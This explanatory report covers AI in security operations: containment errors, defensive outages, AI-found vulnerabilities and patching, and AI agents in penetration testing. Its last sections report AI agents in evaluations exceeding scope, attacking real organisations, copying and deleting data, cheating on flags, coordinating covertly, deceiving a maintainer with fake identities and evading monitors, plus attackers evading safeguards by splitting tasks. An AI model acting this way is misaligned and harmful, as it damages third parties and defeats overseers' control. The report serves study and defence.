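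The two camps disagree less in practice than in their slogans. Aubley would still have a person approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems, and Petrillo accepts automation for routine work. They disagree mainly about ordinary laptops and accounts, where the case for automatic action is strongest because a mistake affects one person and is easy to undo.

### When the detection is right and the action is wrong

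Even software that detected attacks perfectly could do harm by responding to them. If an attacker takes over a domain controller, isolating it stops the attacker from using it, but may also stop everyone else in the office from signing in. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes this as the reason Microsoft developed a more limited response for such servers, in which Defender blocks only particular kinds of traffic in particular directions. Microsoft also applies this response to DNS and DHCP servers, which help computers find each other and join the network.

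A correct action can also be incomplete. If Defender only isolates the accountant's laptop, an attacker who has the accountant's password can still sign in to the mailbox from another device. If it only disables the account, malware on the laptop can keep running. Microsoft therefore recommends using device isolation and user containment together.

AI agents can make a different mistake by containing harmless computers and accounts along with the attacker's. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models on 40 simulated intrusions each. The models could search logs, read emails, isolate computers, block web domains and reset users' accounts. Whenever they acted, they identified the real threat. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

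| Model | Intrusions where it contained anything | Intrusions with at least one wrong containment | Share of the intrusions it acted on that included a wrong containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Barnes concludes that the models can detect attacks but lack restraint, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the most restraint. On average, Claude investigated for ten of 15 steps before acting, while GPT-5.2 acted at about the fourth step. But Claude's lower error rate comes mostly from acting less often. Once it acted, it hit a wrong target about as often as DeepSeek did. The models looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before at most 54% of their containment actions.

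The test probably overstates how recklessly the models would act in a SOC. Although the scoring did not penalise a missed containment, the instructions listed every containment tool with an example of how to use it. The logs and emails also contained text planted to mislead the models, since attackers may try to trigger containment deliberately. Newer models may do better, and no human analysts took the same test. Even so, a team that has measured only how well an agent recognises attacks doesn't know how much harm the agent would do with permission to act.

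The harm from a wrong action depends much more on how many systems it affects and how quickly someone can reverse it than on how sophisticated the tool is. If a language model wrongly isolates one laptop for an hour, one person loses an hour's work, while a simple rule that blocks the company's own mail server disrupts email for everyone. A team can reasonably demand more certainty before letting software block a server than before letting it isolate a laptop.

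Analysts also need to be able to undo an action while it is in force. An isolated laptop stays connected to Defender, so an analyst can release it remotely. But if the same software locked every administrator's account, the people able to undo the mistake might be unable to sign in.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, a fault in its network kept visitors from reaching its customers' websites for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, the network failed to serve 28% of its customers' applications for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces both outages to changes meant to improve its defences.

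The November change was an automatic update to a classifier that distinguishes human visitors from bots. Cloudflare's AI models learn from the traffic on its network, and the company updates them constantly because attackers keep changing their methods. The update produced a corrupted configuration file, which crashed the software that read it. The network then dropped visitors' traffic, although it could have let the traffic through without the latest bot scores. The December outage began when Cloudflare changed a tool that its security analysts used. It made the change in a hurry to protect customers from a newly found flaw in React, which is widely used software for building websites.

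The November outage happened because the software around the classifier failed before the classifier could mistake people for bots. Testing the model's accuracy would not have caught the problem.

Both changes reached data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds. Cloudflare tested new software in stages but sent out configuration changes, including updates to the classifier, all at once. Many other AI defences change more often through new data and settings than through new code, so a company that carefully tests only its code may miss most of the changes to its defences.

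Repairs took longer than they should have, partly because Cloudflare's own security controls blocked staff from the tools they needed. Some internal systems had also failed with the network. Cloudflare has since set out to change its emergency access procedures.

The best-known failure of this kind came earlier, on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its EDR software on Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start up to receive the correction, so staff had to repair each one by hand. The update contained new detection data but no new program code, much like Cloudflare's changes a year later. CrowdStrike afterwards promised to release such updates in stages.

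### Releasing changes in stages

A staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty defensive change, though it doesn't make a fault less likely. The change goes to a small group of computers first and reaches the next group only if nothing has broken. Suppose a company with 20,000 computers sends a new rule to 1% of them, then 10%, then half, then all, waiting an hour between stages. If the rule makes the first 200 computers crash, the company stops there and the other 19,800 are unaffected.

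Cloudflare already released software in stages and planned to do the same for configuration. Each release starts with Cloudflare's own employees' traffic and then moves to growing shares of its customers, beginning with those on free plans. Each team decides beforehand which measurements would show a failure and how long to wait before the next stage. If a measurement shows a failure, the system automatically restores the previous version.

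Cloudflare also planned to stop a failure in one product from spreading to others. If the bot classifier breaks, the rest of the network should keep running with a sensible default, such as letting visitors through. That default is reasonable for a bot filter, but in a tool that keeps intruders out, it would let attackers in whenever the tool failed. Each team therefore has to decide whether it would be worse for a broken tool to let everyone through or to block everyone.

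Staging leaves the last computers to get a new protection exposed for longer. In the example, half the company waits three hours. Cloudflare rushed out its December change to avoid such a delay, but it now considers near-instant release useful in many cases and rarely necessary. For most changes, avoiding a failure across the whole network is worth a few hours of delay.

Waiting an hour between stages will reveal a crash, but not a rule that blocks a program the finance department runs on the last day of each month. Prinos and Brush cite Microsoft's advice to leave a new blocking rule in audit mode for 30 days, which is long enough to include most monthly routines. The team can then review what the rule would have blocked and add exceptions before turning on blocking.

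A team can introduce automatic containment the same way. It can let Defender act on the IT department's own laptops first, keep other device groups at "no automated response", and then extend the permission group by group. But Microsoft, not the customer, decides when to update the detectors behind the feature, so a group of laptops that went a month without a wrong isolation may face a different detector the next month.

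## Finding and patching flaws faster than systems can absorb them

Patches, which are updates that close security flaws in software, are among the most frequent changes organisations make to their defences. AI now finds far more flaws than people did, and somebody still has to install each fix without breaking the system it protects.

### From a report to a repaired system

Suppose a researcher reports that a mail program runs hidden code when it opens a certain kind of attachment. The program's maker confirms the report by reproducing the fault, then ranks the flaw against others waiting to be fixed, writes a patch and tests it. The maker usually publishes the flaw under a CVE number, which identifies its entry in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Every organisation that uses the program then checks whether it runs the affected version, decides how urgent the flaw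 is, tests the patch with its own systems and deploys it.

AI has sped up the search for flaws most. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) describes how Mozilla engineers connected Anthropic's models to their existing testing software and found and fixed 271 bugs for a single Firefox release. Microsoft credits AI with helping to write fixes as well as find flaws, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

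Fixing and publishing flaws takes longer than finding them. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use its models to look for flaws. Only 126 of them had become published CVEs when the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 by 9 November. The other findings weren't necessarily false alarms, since makers may have fixed some without publishing them and may still be working on others. But the number of flaws a model has found is a poor measure of how many have been repaired.

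The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, warns that AI can find more flaws than analysts can verify, coordinate and patch. When the number of published flaws dips, it is often because people are on holiday or ill. Bad reports also take up their time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January because AI-generated ones were overwhelming the team, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026).

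Patching is slow even when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The ratings company Moody's found that such flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026).

### When one machine trusts another

A software maker with too many reports of flaws may ask a second AI system to confirm them. That system often gets notes from a static analyser, a tool that reads code without running it and lists which safety checks are in place. The October 2026 study *Trusting the Tool* tested what happens when those notes are wrong.

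The researchers used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each made up of a function with a known flaw and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four Chinese vendors carried out 16,572 audits, judging whether a function was vulnerable. The researchers kept the code the same and changed the notes. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that a check added by the repair was missing. A model could refute either kind by reading the function.

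False assurances misled the models more than false alarms did. Given true notes, deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the flawed functions, but given false assurances about the same operations, it recognised only 64%. In a follow-up test, four of the seven models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, and deepseek-chat cleared 79% of the repaired functions with them, compared with 67% without.

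The models' answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms, usually by going to the line in question and finding the check. It disputed only 28% of the false assurances and more often repeated them as fact. Yet when the researchers asked it in a separate call to check each note against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could have caught most of the false assurances if it had checked them. The triage agents that treated an empty search as a sign of safety made a similar mistake.

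One machine's error can pass through a second. If the analyser wrongly reports that the mail program checks the length of an attachment's name, the auditor may rely on that result and close a report of a real flaw. The record will then show matching results from two tools.

Rewording the instructions didn't reliably help. When the researchers presented assurances as claims to be verified, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On a new set it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a note had no effect.

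A separate checking step worked better. One call compared each note with the code and flagged any contradictions for the auditor. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, and the rate did not fall when the notes were true. The step also doubled the number of calls. A second model, qwen-plus, gained six points, which could again be chance.

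The researchers invented the false notes, and real analysers make different mistakes, some of which are probably harder to refute. A team building such a system should still first check the analyser's claims that code is safe, because the models already check its warnings about flaws.

### Ranking 100,000 flaws

Microsoft's monthly release in November 2026 fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. Microsoft had fixed fewer flaws in January and February than in the same months of 2025, but it fixed 622 in July, 974 in September and 1,411 in October, according to IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞* (2026). The November count includes 142 flaws in the Edge browser. KrebsOnSecurity excludes these and counts 1,093, still 17 times the figure for the previous November.

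Across all makers, the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. FIRST had forecast about 59,000 in February, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), and raised its forecast to 66,000 in June. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Some of it comes from old flaws that VulnCheck and the code-hosting site GitHub have been adding to the catalogue.

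Attackers use very few of these flaws. Bressers put the number known to have been exploited at 1,363, or about one in 73, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added only 217 to its narrower list by the November release. Exploited flaws are also increasing much more slowly than published ones. In VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year, published flaws rose by 45% and exploited ones by 10%, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (2026).

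Ranking flaws therefore matters more than any other decision in the chain. A team that patched in random order would fix about 72 unexploited flaws for each exploited one. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a ranking tool, for the same reason as in triage.

A software maker's severity rating is a poor guide to what attackers are using. Microsoft rated 63 of its November flaws critical, but the only flaw under attack, in Outlook, was also the only one in the release rated "moderate". Opening a message file prepared by an attacker could leak a scrambled form of the user's login secret. A team working down the list by severity would have reached it last. Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) notes that this was the third month in a row that attackers were using a flaw rated below critical.

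Ranking flaws by known attacks has a weakness too, because it relies on someone having noticed an attack. Rapid7 (2026) found that several of the flaws Microsoft fixed in May appeared on CISA's list within days. A critical flaw that nobody is exploiting when its fix is released may be under attack by the end of the week.

A June 2026 CISA directive tells US civilian agencies to rank flaws by four criteria, including whether attackers are known to exploit them and whether the affected system is exposed. If a flaw meets all four, agencies have three days to fix it and must also investigate whether someone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop.

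A company can't learn from a public catalogue of flaws which of its own systems are exposed. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells patching software, told KrebsOnSecurity that 44% of this year's exploited flaws were in remote-access tools, IT management software and devices at the edge of the network. A company can't rank the flaws in an old remote-access server if it doesn't know it still has the server. An AI system that ranks flaws also needs an inventory of the company's systems.

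The number of flaws also overstates the work of installing the fixes, because software makers bundle them. Splashtop counts 174 Office flaws fixed in seven updates, and nine flaws in the Exchange mail server fixed in one. FIRST expects the load on teams that patch live systems to stay steady, while teams that maintain software face roughly twice as much work. But a larger bundle changes more things at once. The November update for Windows 11 also tightened checks on signed administration scripts, so companies may have to convert and re-sign some older ones, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Patch-Flut im November*. The update could stop a nightly backup that depends on such a script.

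### Four outages in six days

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, soon said that institutions were patching newly found flaws and that some systems weren't coming back as expected. Senator Mark Warner blamed pressure to patch flaws immediately and "often all at once", according to WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, attributed the bank and NSA outages specifically to security patches for flaws found by AI.

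The organisations' own explanations were narrower.

| Outage | The organisation's explanation | What others added |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A dormant software defect, extra traffic and reduced server capacity | Only general remarks about patching |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | A newly installed router flooded the network, for unknown reasons | The router's maker said the device worked as intended |
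| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems | An FBI official traced it to a software release that morning |
| NSA, 17 November | "Scheduled routine maintenance" | Clayton said a security patch had stopped systems from restarting |

Judging by Microsoft's account, haste probably did not cause the outage. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* reports that the defect arrived in July with a fix for an earlier problem. Microsoft released that fix in stages over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests missed the defect because they used older, weaker machines, which were less prone to it.

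About 15 hours before the outage, a fault moved traffic from the Teams chat service onto the servers that also handled email. Nearly 14% of those servers' capacity was already out of service. As servers froze, Microsoft's systems sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then froze too. More than 80% stopped responding in under two hours. A staged rollout catches faults that appear during the rollout, but this one needed a combination of conditions that didn't arise until November.

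The FAA's failure followed a router installation, not a security patch. The contractor L3Harris installed it in El Dorado, Arkansas, because the telephone company was retiring an old copper line, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in KUAF's *El Dorado router upgrade blamed for nationwide ground stop* (2026). The network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted radio and radar at 17 of 22 control centres. L3Harris had done the same work thousands of times, Duffy said in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, and investigators had not found the root cause.

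A link between the JPMorgan outage and patching is possible but unproven. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports the FBI official's statement about a software release, but a release can contain a security patch, a new feature or both. A source at an unnamed major bank told Reuters that the bank was rushing to deal with a wave of patches. JPMorgan called the outage an isolated incident caused by a bug.

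The link is most direct for the NSA. Clayton said the agency had been patching flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Two people familiar with the matter called his remarks generally accurate, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). The agency mentioned only maintenance, which could include patching.

Whether the NSA patched in haste is less clear. PHP's developers had released the fix on 21 October, nearly four weeks before the outage. WOKV's *NSA internal communication system down* (2026) cites one source who said the network had already been unstable for weeks, so the patch may have brought down a system that was close to failing. It's also uncertain how much AI contributed. KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Runs the Ransomware Group Qilin?* (2026) says OpenAI took part in the research on the PHP flaws, but The Vanguard USA relays a report that nobody has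 established whether an AI system or a person found them.

Unnamed sources told the news site Nextgov/FCW that rapid patching had caused most of the outages. The published explanations support this for at most one of the four. Clayton told Congress there was no sign that the outages were related. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, found the timing too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official account.

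### Patch now or test first

Hurried patching can cause outages, even if it caused few of these. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage followed a rushed change to protect customers from a new flaw. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated attack tests, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

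Delaying a patch is also risky. A commentary from the SANS Institute argues that organisations must install patches as soon as they come out, because criminals take them apart to work out how to attack systems that don't have them yet. It also argues that waiting for a flaw to appear on CISA's list is too late. Clubic reports that VulnCheck saw the first attempt to exploit a set of flaws in supermarket refrigeration controllers 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws were published.

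That case was unusually fast. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, or very roughly one in 200 of those published. For most flaws, a week of testing therefore adds little risk. But for 23% of the exploited flaws, attacks had begun by the day of publication. In those cases, every day of testing leaves the system open to an attack already in use, and even a patch installed at once may come too late. In its directive, CISA therefore asks agencies to look for a break-in as well as install the fix.

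The choice depends on the ranking, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a break-in would cost a company $20 million. Suppose also that an untested patch has a 1% chance of stopping the company's payment system, which would cost $1 million, and that a week of testing would prevent this. Skipping the test then has an expected cost of $10,000.

| Type of flaw | Chance of a break-in during the week | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
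|---|---|---|---|
| No known attacks | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | Test first |
| Attackers already using it | 1 in 100 | $200,000 | Patch now |

The two costs are equal when the chance of a break-in is 1 in 2,000. Teams don't know that chance precisely, but they can often tell whether a flaw is above or below that level. Exposure also matters. The NSA's network has no connection to the internet, so its PHP flaws would have been much harder for an outside attacker to reach than those of a public website. That would normally be a reason to allow more time for testing, although an insider could still exploit them.

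For ordinary laptops the calculation favours patching soon, because one broken laptop costs little, provided the company releases the patch in stages.

A technology adviser writing in Observer recommends deciding beforehand which systems must not go down and which must not be exposed, and giving the two groups different patching deadlines. A payments platform may belong in both groups, in which case a named senior leader has to decide which risk to accept. Shorter deadlines alone may not speed up patching. Experts in a Federal News Network report, summarised in ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026), warned that shorter deadlines could slow it down in some cases.

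Teams can sometimes gain time to test a patch by blocking attacks before they repair the flaw. On the day PHP's developers released their fix, Cloudflare added firewall rules to block attempts to exploit the flaws, which gave websites on its network some protection while their owners prepared to update. Such a rule blocks only the forms of attack its writers foresaw. Some governments took their websites offline instead, which also causes an outage, but they could choose when it happened.

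A team that patches before it has finished testing also needs a quick way to restore the previous version. Microsoft had one for recent changes, but it couldn't quickly reverse a defect introduced in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Its engineers had to write a new update during the outage, then install it on one group of servers at a time, restarting each machine before and after.

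## Giving AI agents attack work

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report how far they got. The tests can show how an intruder could combine unpatched flaws to reach the payroll system, for example, which a list of the flaws doesn't show. AI agents now do much of this work. Criminals and intelligence services use similar agents, and sometimes the same software.

### Tests, evaluations and attacks

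Before an authorised test, the testers and the owner of the systems agree on its scope, meaning which systems the testers may attack. If an accountant's laptop is in scope but the outside payroll firm is not, the testers must not follow a connection from the laptop into the firm's systems.

AI developers and government institutes run capability evaluations to learn how much a model could help an attacker. The target is usually a fictional company on a simulated network, and the task is to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Evaluators often switch off the filters that stop a public model from helping with hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do.

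Real attackers, who have no permission or agreed scope, can still use testers' tools. A developer released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October because attackers were using it, but copies still circulate. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes how an operator connects the tool to a language model and gives it a target and an objective in ordinary language. The software splits the objective into tasks for several agents, and a dashboard lets the operator follow their work and intervene.

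Agents can now carry out nearly every technical stage of an intrusion, including mapping the target's systems, finding a way in, moving between machines and copying data. People still choose the target and the goal, and step in when the agents get stuck or have to choose between routes. In an authorised test, people also judge whether a step might disrupt a live service and check that the reported flaws are real.

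### Agents against professional testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals, six existing AI agents and a new agent, ARTEMIS, on a large university's live network of about 8,000 computers. In ARTEMIS, which the researchers built, a lead agent hands work to several others at once, and a separate step checks findings before submission.

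ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Existing agents such as OpenAI's Codex did worse than most of the professionals. As in alert triage, results depended heavily on how the developers had organised the agent.

About 82% of ARTEMIS's reports were valid, or nine out of eleven. The agents made more false reports than the professionals did. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with programs that have graphical interfaces.

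The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Over ten hours that saves $420, enough to pay a professional for seven hours of checking the agent's reports. Checking eleven reports should take less time than that, so the agent is probably still cheaper with a careful review.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. This made the agents' work easier than in an ordinary engagement, so the results don't show how far ARTEMIS would have got against an active defence. Participants had at most ten hours, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The groups were too small for a reliable statistical comparison.

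A company can't tell from the number of valid findings how many flaws the agent missed, so a short report isn't proof that its systems are safe.

Newer models are more capable. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But a penetration tester also has to stay within the agreed scope, and in 2026 agents went beyond the intended limits in tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI.

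### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capability evaluations. In each, the task was to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access but didn't list the systems it was allowed to attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the failure to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company knew that the test machines had internet access. In a September assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, which appears first in the table.

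| Model | What it did | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
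| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the intrusions at the time. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and found three cases within a day. The earliest of those three dated from April, and the fourth case dated from January. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. But PyPI, the public repository where Claude had published the package, automatically removed it after about an hour.

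Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records of 141,006 test runs, and this search missed the January incident. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and that the models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had dismissed strong evidence that they weren't in a simulation and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

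The new conclusion rests partly on reruns of the Mythos 5 incident. Researchers restarted the model at various points and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same tool results without the preceding text, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

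An agent's stated reasons can also mislead the software that supervises it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The filters in Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. But penetration testers may have to turn such filters off, since they can block the work the testers want done.

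In July Anthropic thought Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if its instructions had clearly stated the scope. Later evidence is mixed. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in reruns that contained clues that the attack was unauthorised. But in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, these models had always written, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so the rates may not apply to real systems.

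### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents broke through a technical boundary while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. The agents worked on isolated computers and could install software only through an internal package service. According to OpenAI (2026), they had no direct internet access, but the package service did.

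On 8 July, agents began using a previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions in four and a half days.

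The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used the package service as a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the scoring also checked whether a model had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

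Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. One paused for that reason, but another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently question goals passed on by other agents, so a second agent with the same goal is a poor substitute for a supervisor.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the break-in.

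| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring tools detected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
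| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy activity knocked out the package service | OpenAI closed the known route and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected intruders in its systems | It cut off their access |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face therefore stopped the intrusion six days before OpenAI's own alert. A SOC can learn the most from the June decision, because the alert was correct and the staff traced it to the right source. They may have treated it as a benign trigger because it came from an authorised test. The test explains why there was scanning, but someone still has to check whether the scanning is within the test's limits.

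METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June.

### Unsanctioned actions at the UK institute

AISI ran 122 tests with seven models, which had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It didn't tell them to leave real people and organisations alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need to be told.

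AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, a rate of one in 35.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The agent also left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

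AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. But it had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. AISI now plans to add such monitoring and to require a reason for every grant of internet access.

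In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI also overstepped partly because they couldn't solve a task, or thought they couldn't. A human tester who can't get in says so in the report and still gets paid, and an agent needs a similar way to stop. But impossible tasks don't explain every case, because some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

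The rate of such failures depends so much on the setup that nobody can estimate it for ordinary penetration tests. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs. Anthropic searched well over 100,000 runs and found the incidents in seven, but it is unclear how many of those it searched gave Claude an open connection and a reason to use it.

Unlike these evaluations, commercial tests often use public models with more safeguards, but they target real systems that are connected to others outside the scope. Checking beforehand what the agent's machine can reach would have exposed the fault at Anthropic, but it wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents found a flaw in the boundary.

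### What attackers delegate

In November 2025 Anthropic described one of the first documented cyberattack campaigns carried out mostly by an AI agent. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and had got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only a handful of times in each attempt, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). The attackers got around the model's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking steps and presenting it as routine security testing.

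Claude also invented usernames and passwords, and claimed to have extracted secret information that was actually public. Such errors slow an attacker down because someone has to check the agent's findings, just as a company has to check those of a penetration test. ICAEW's *November cyber roundup* notes that critics found Anthropic's report too short on detail to verify and thought the technology still too unwieldy for automated attacks.

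CrowdStrike documented four campaigns between May and August 2026 in which agents made decisions and ran commands themselves. One attacker broke into at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina using two agents, one to choose each step and one to carry it out. CrowdStrike found that such agents often reach their goal within an hour (Mynavi News, *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明*, 2026).

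The least skilled of the four attackers, based in Indonesia, gave Claude Code more than 800 sets of instructions, mostly copied from public websites. This attacker knew little about security and sometimes had to prompt the model manually to keep it going, according to *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, a Russian-language account of the same report. The attacker still got into several Indonesian government domains. CrowdStrike could study these campaigns because the attackers had left their files publicly accessible online, so more careful groups are probably missing from the sample.

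Agents also let one operator attack many organisations at once. In the 11 days from 17 October, a Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a person choosing targets and goals while the model chose the commands. The operator still intervened at decision points.

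It's less clear how many of these attacks succeeded. In its report, CrowdStrike confirms activity after a break-in at nine organisations. But the company told CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence.

Even these attacks weren't fully autonomous. Google researcher Rohit Nambiar told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved (*ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*). But keeping a person in charge takes an attacker little effort if that person only has to give occasional instructions.

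### What the agencies report

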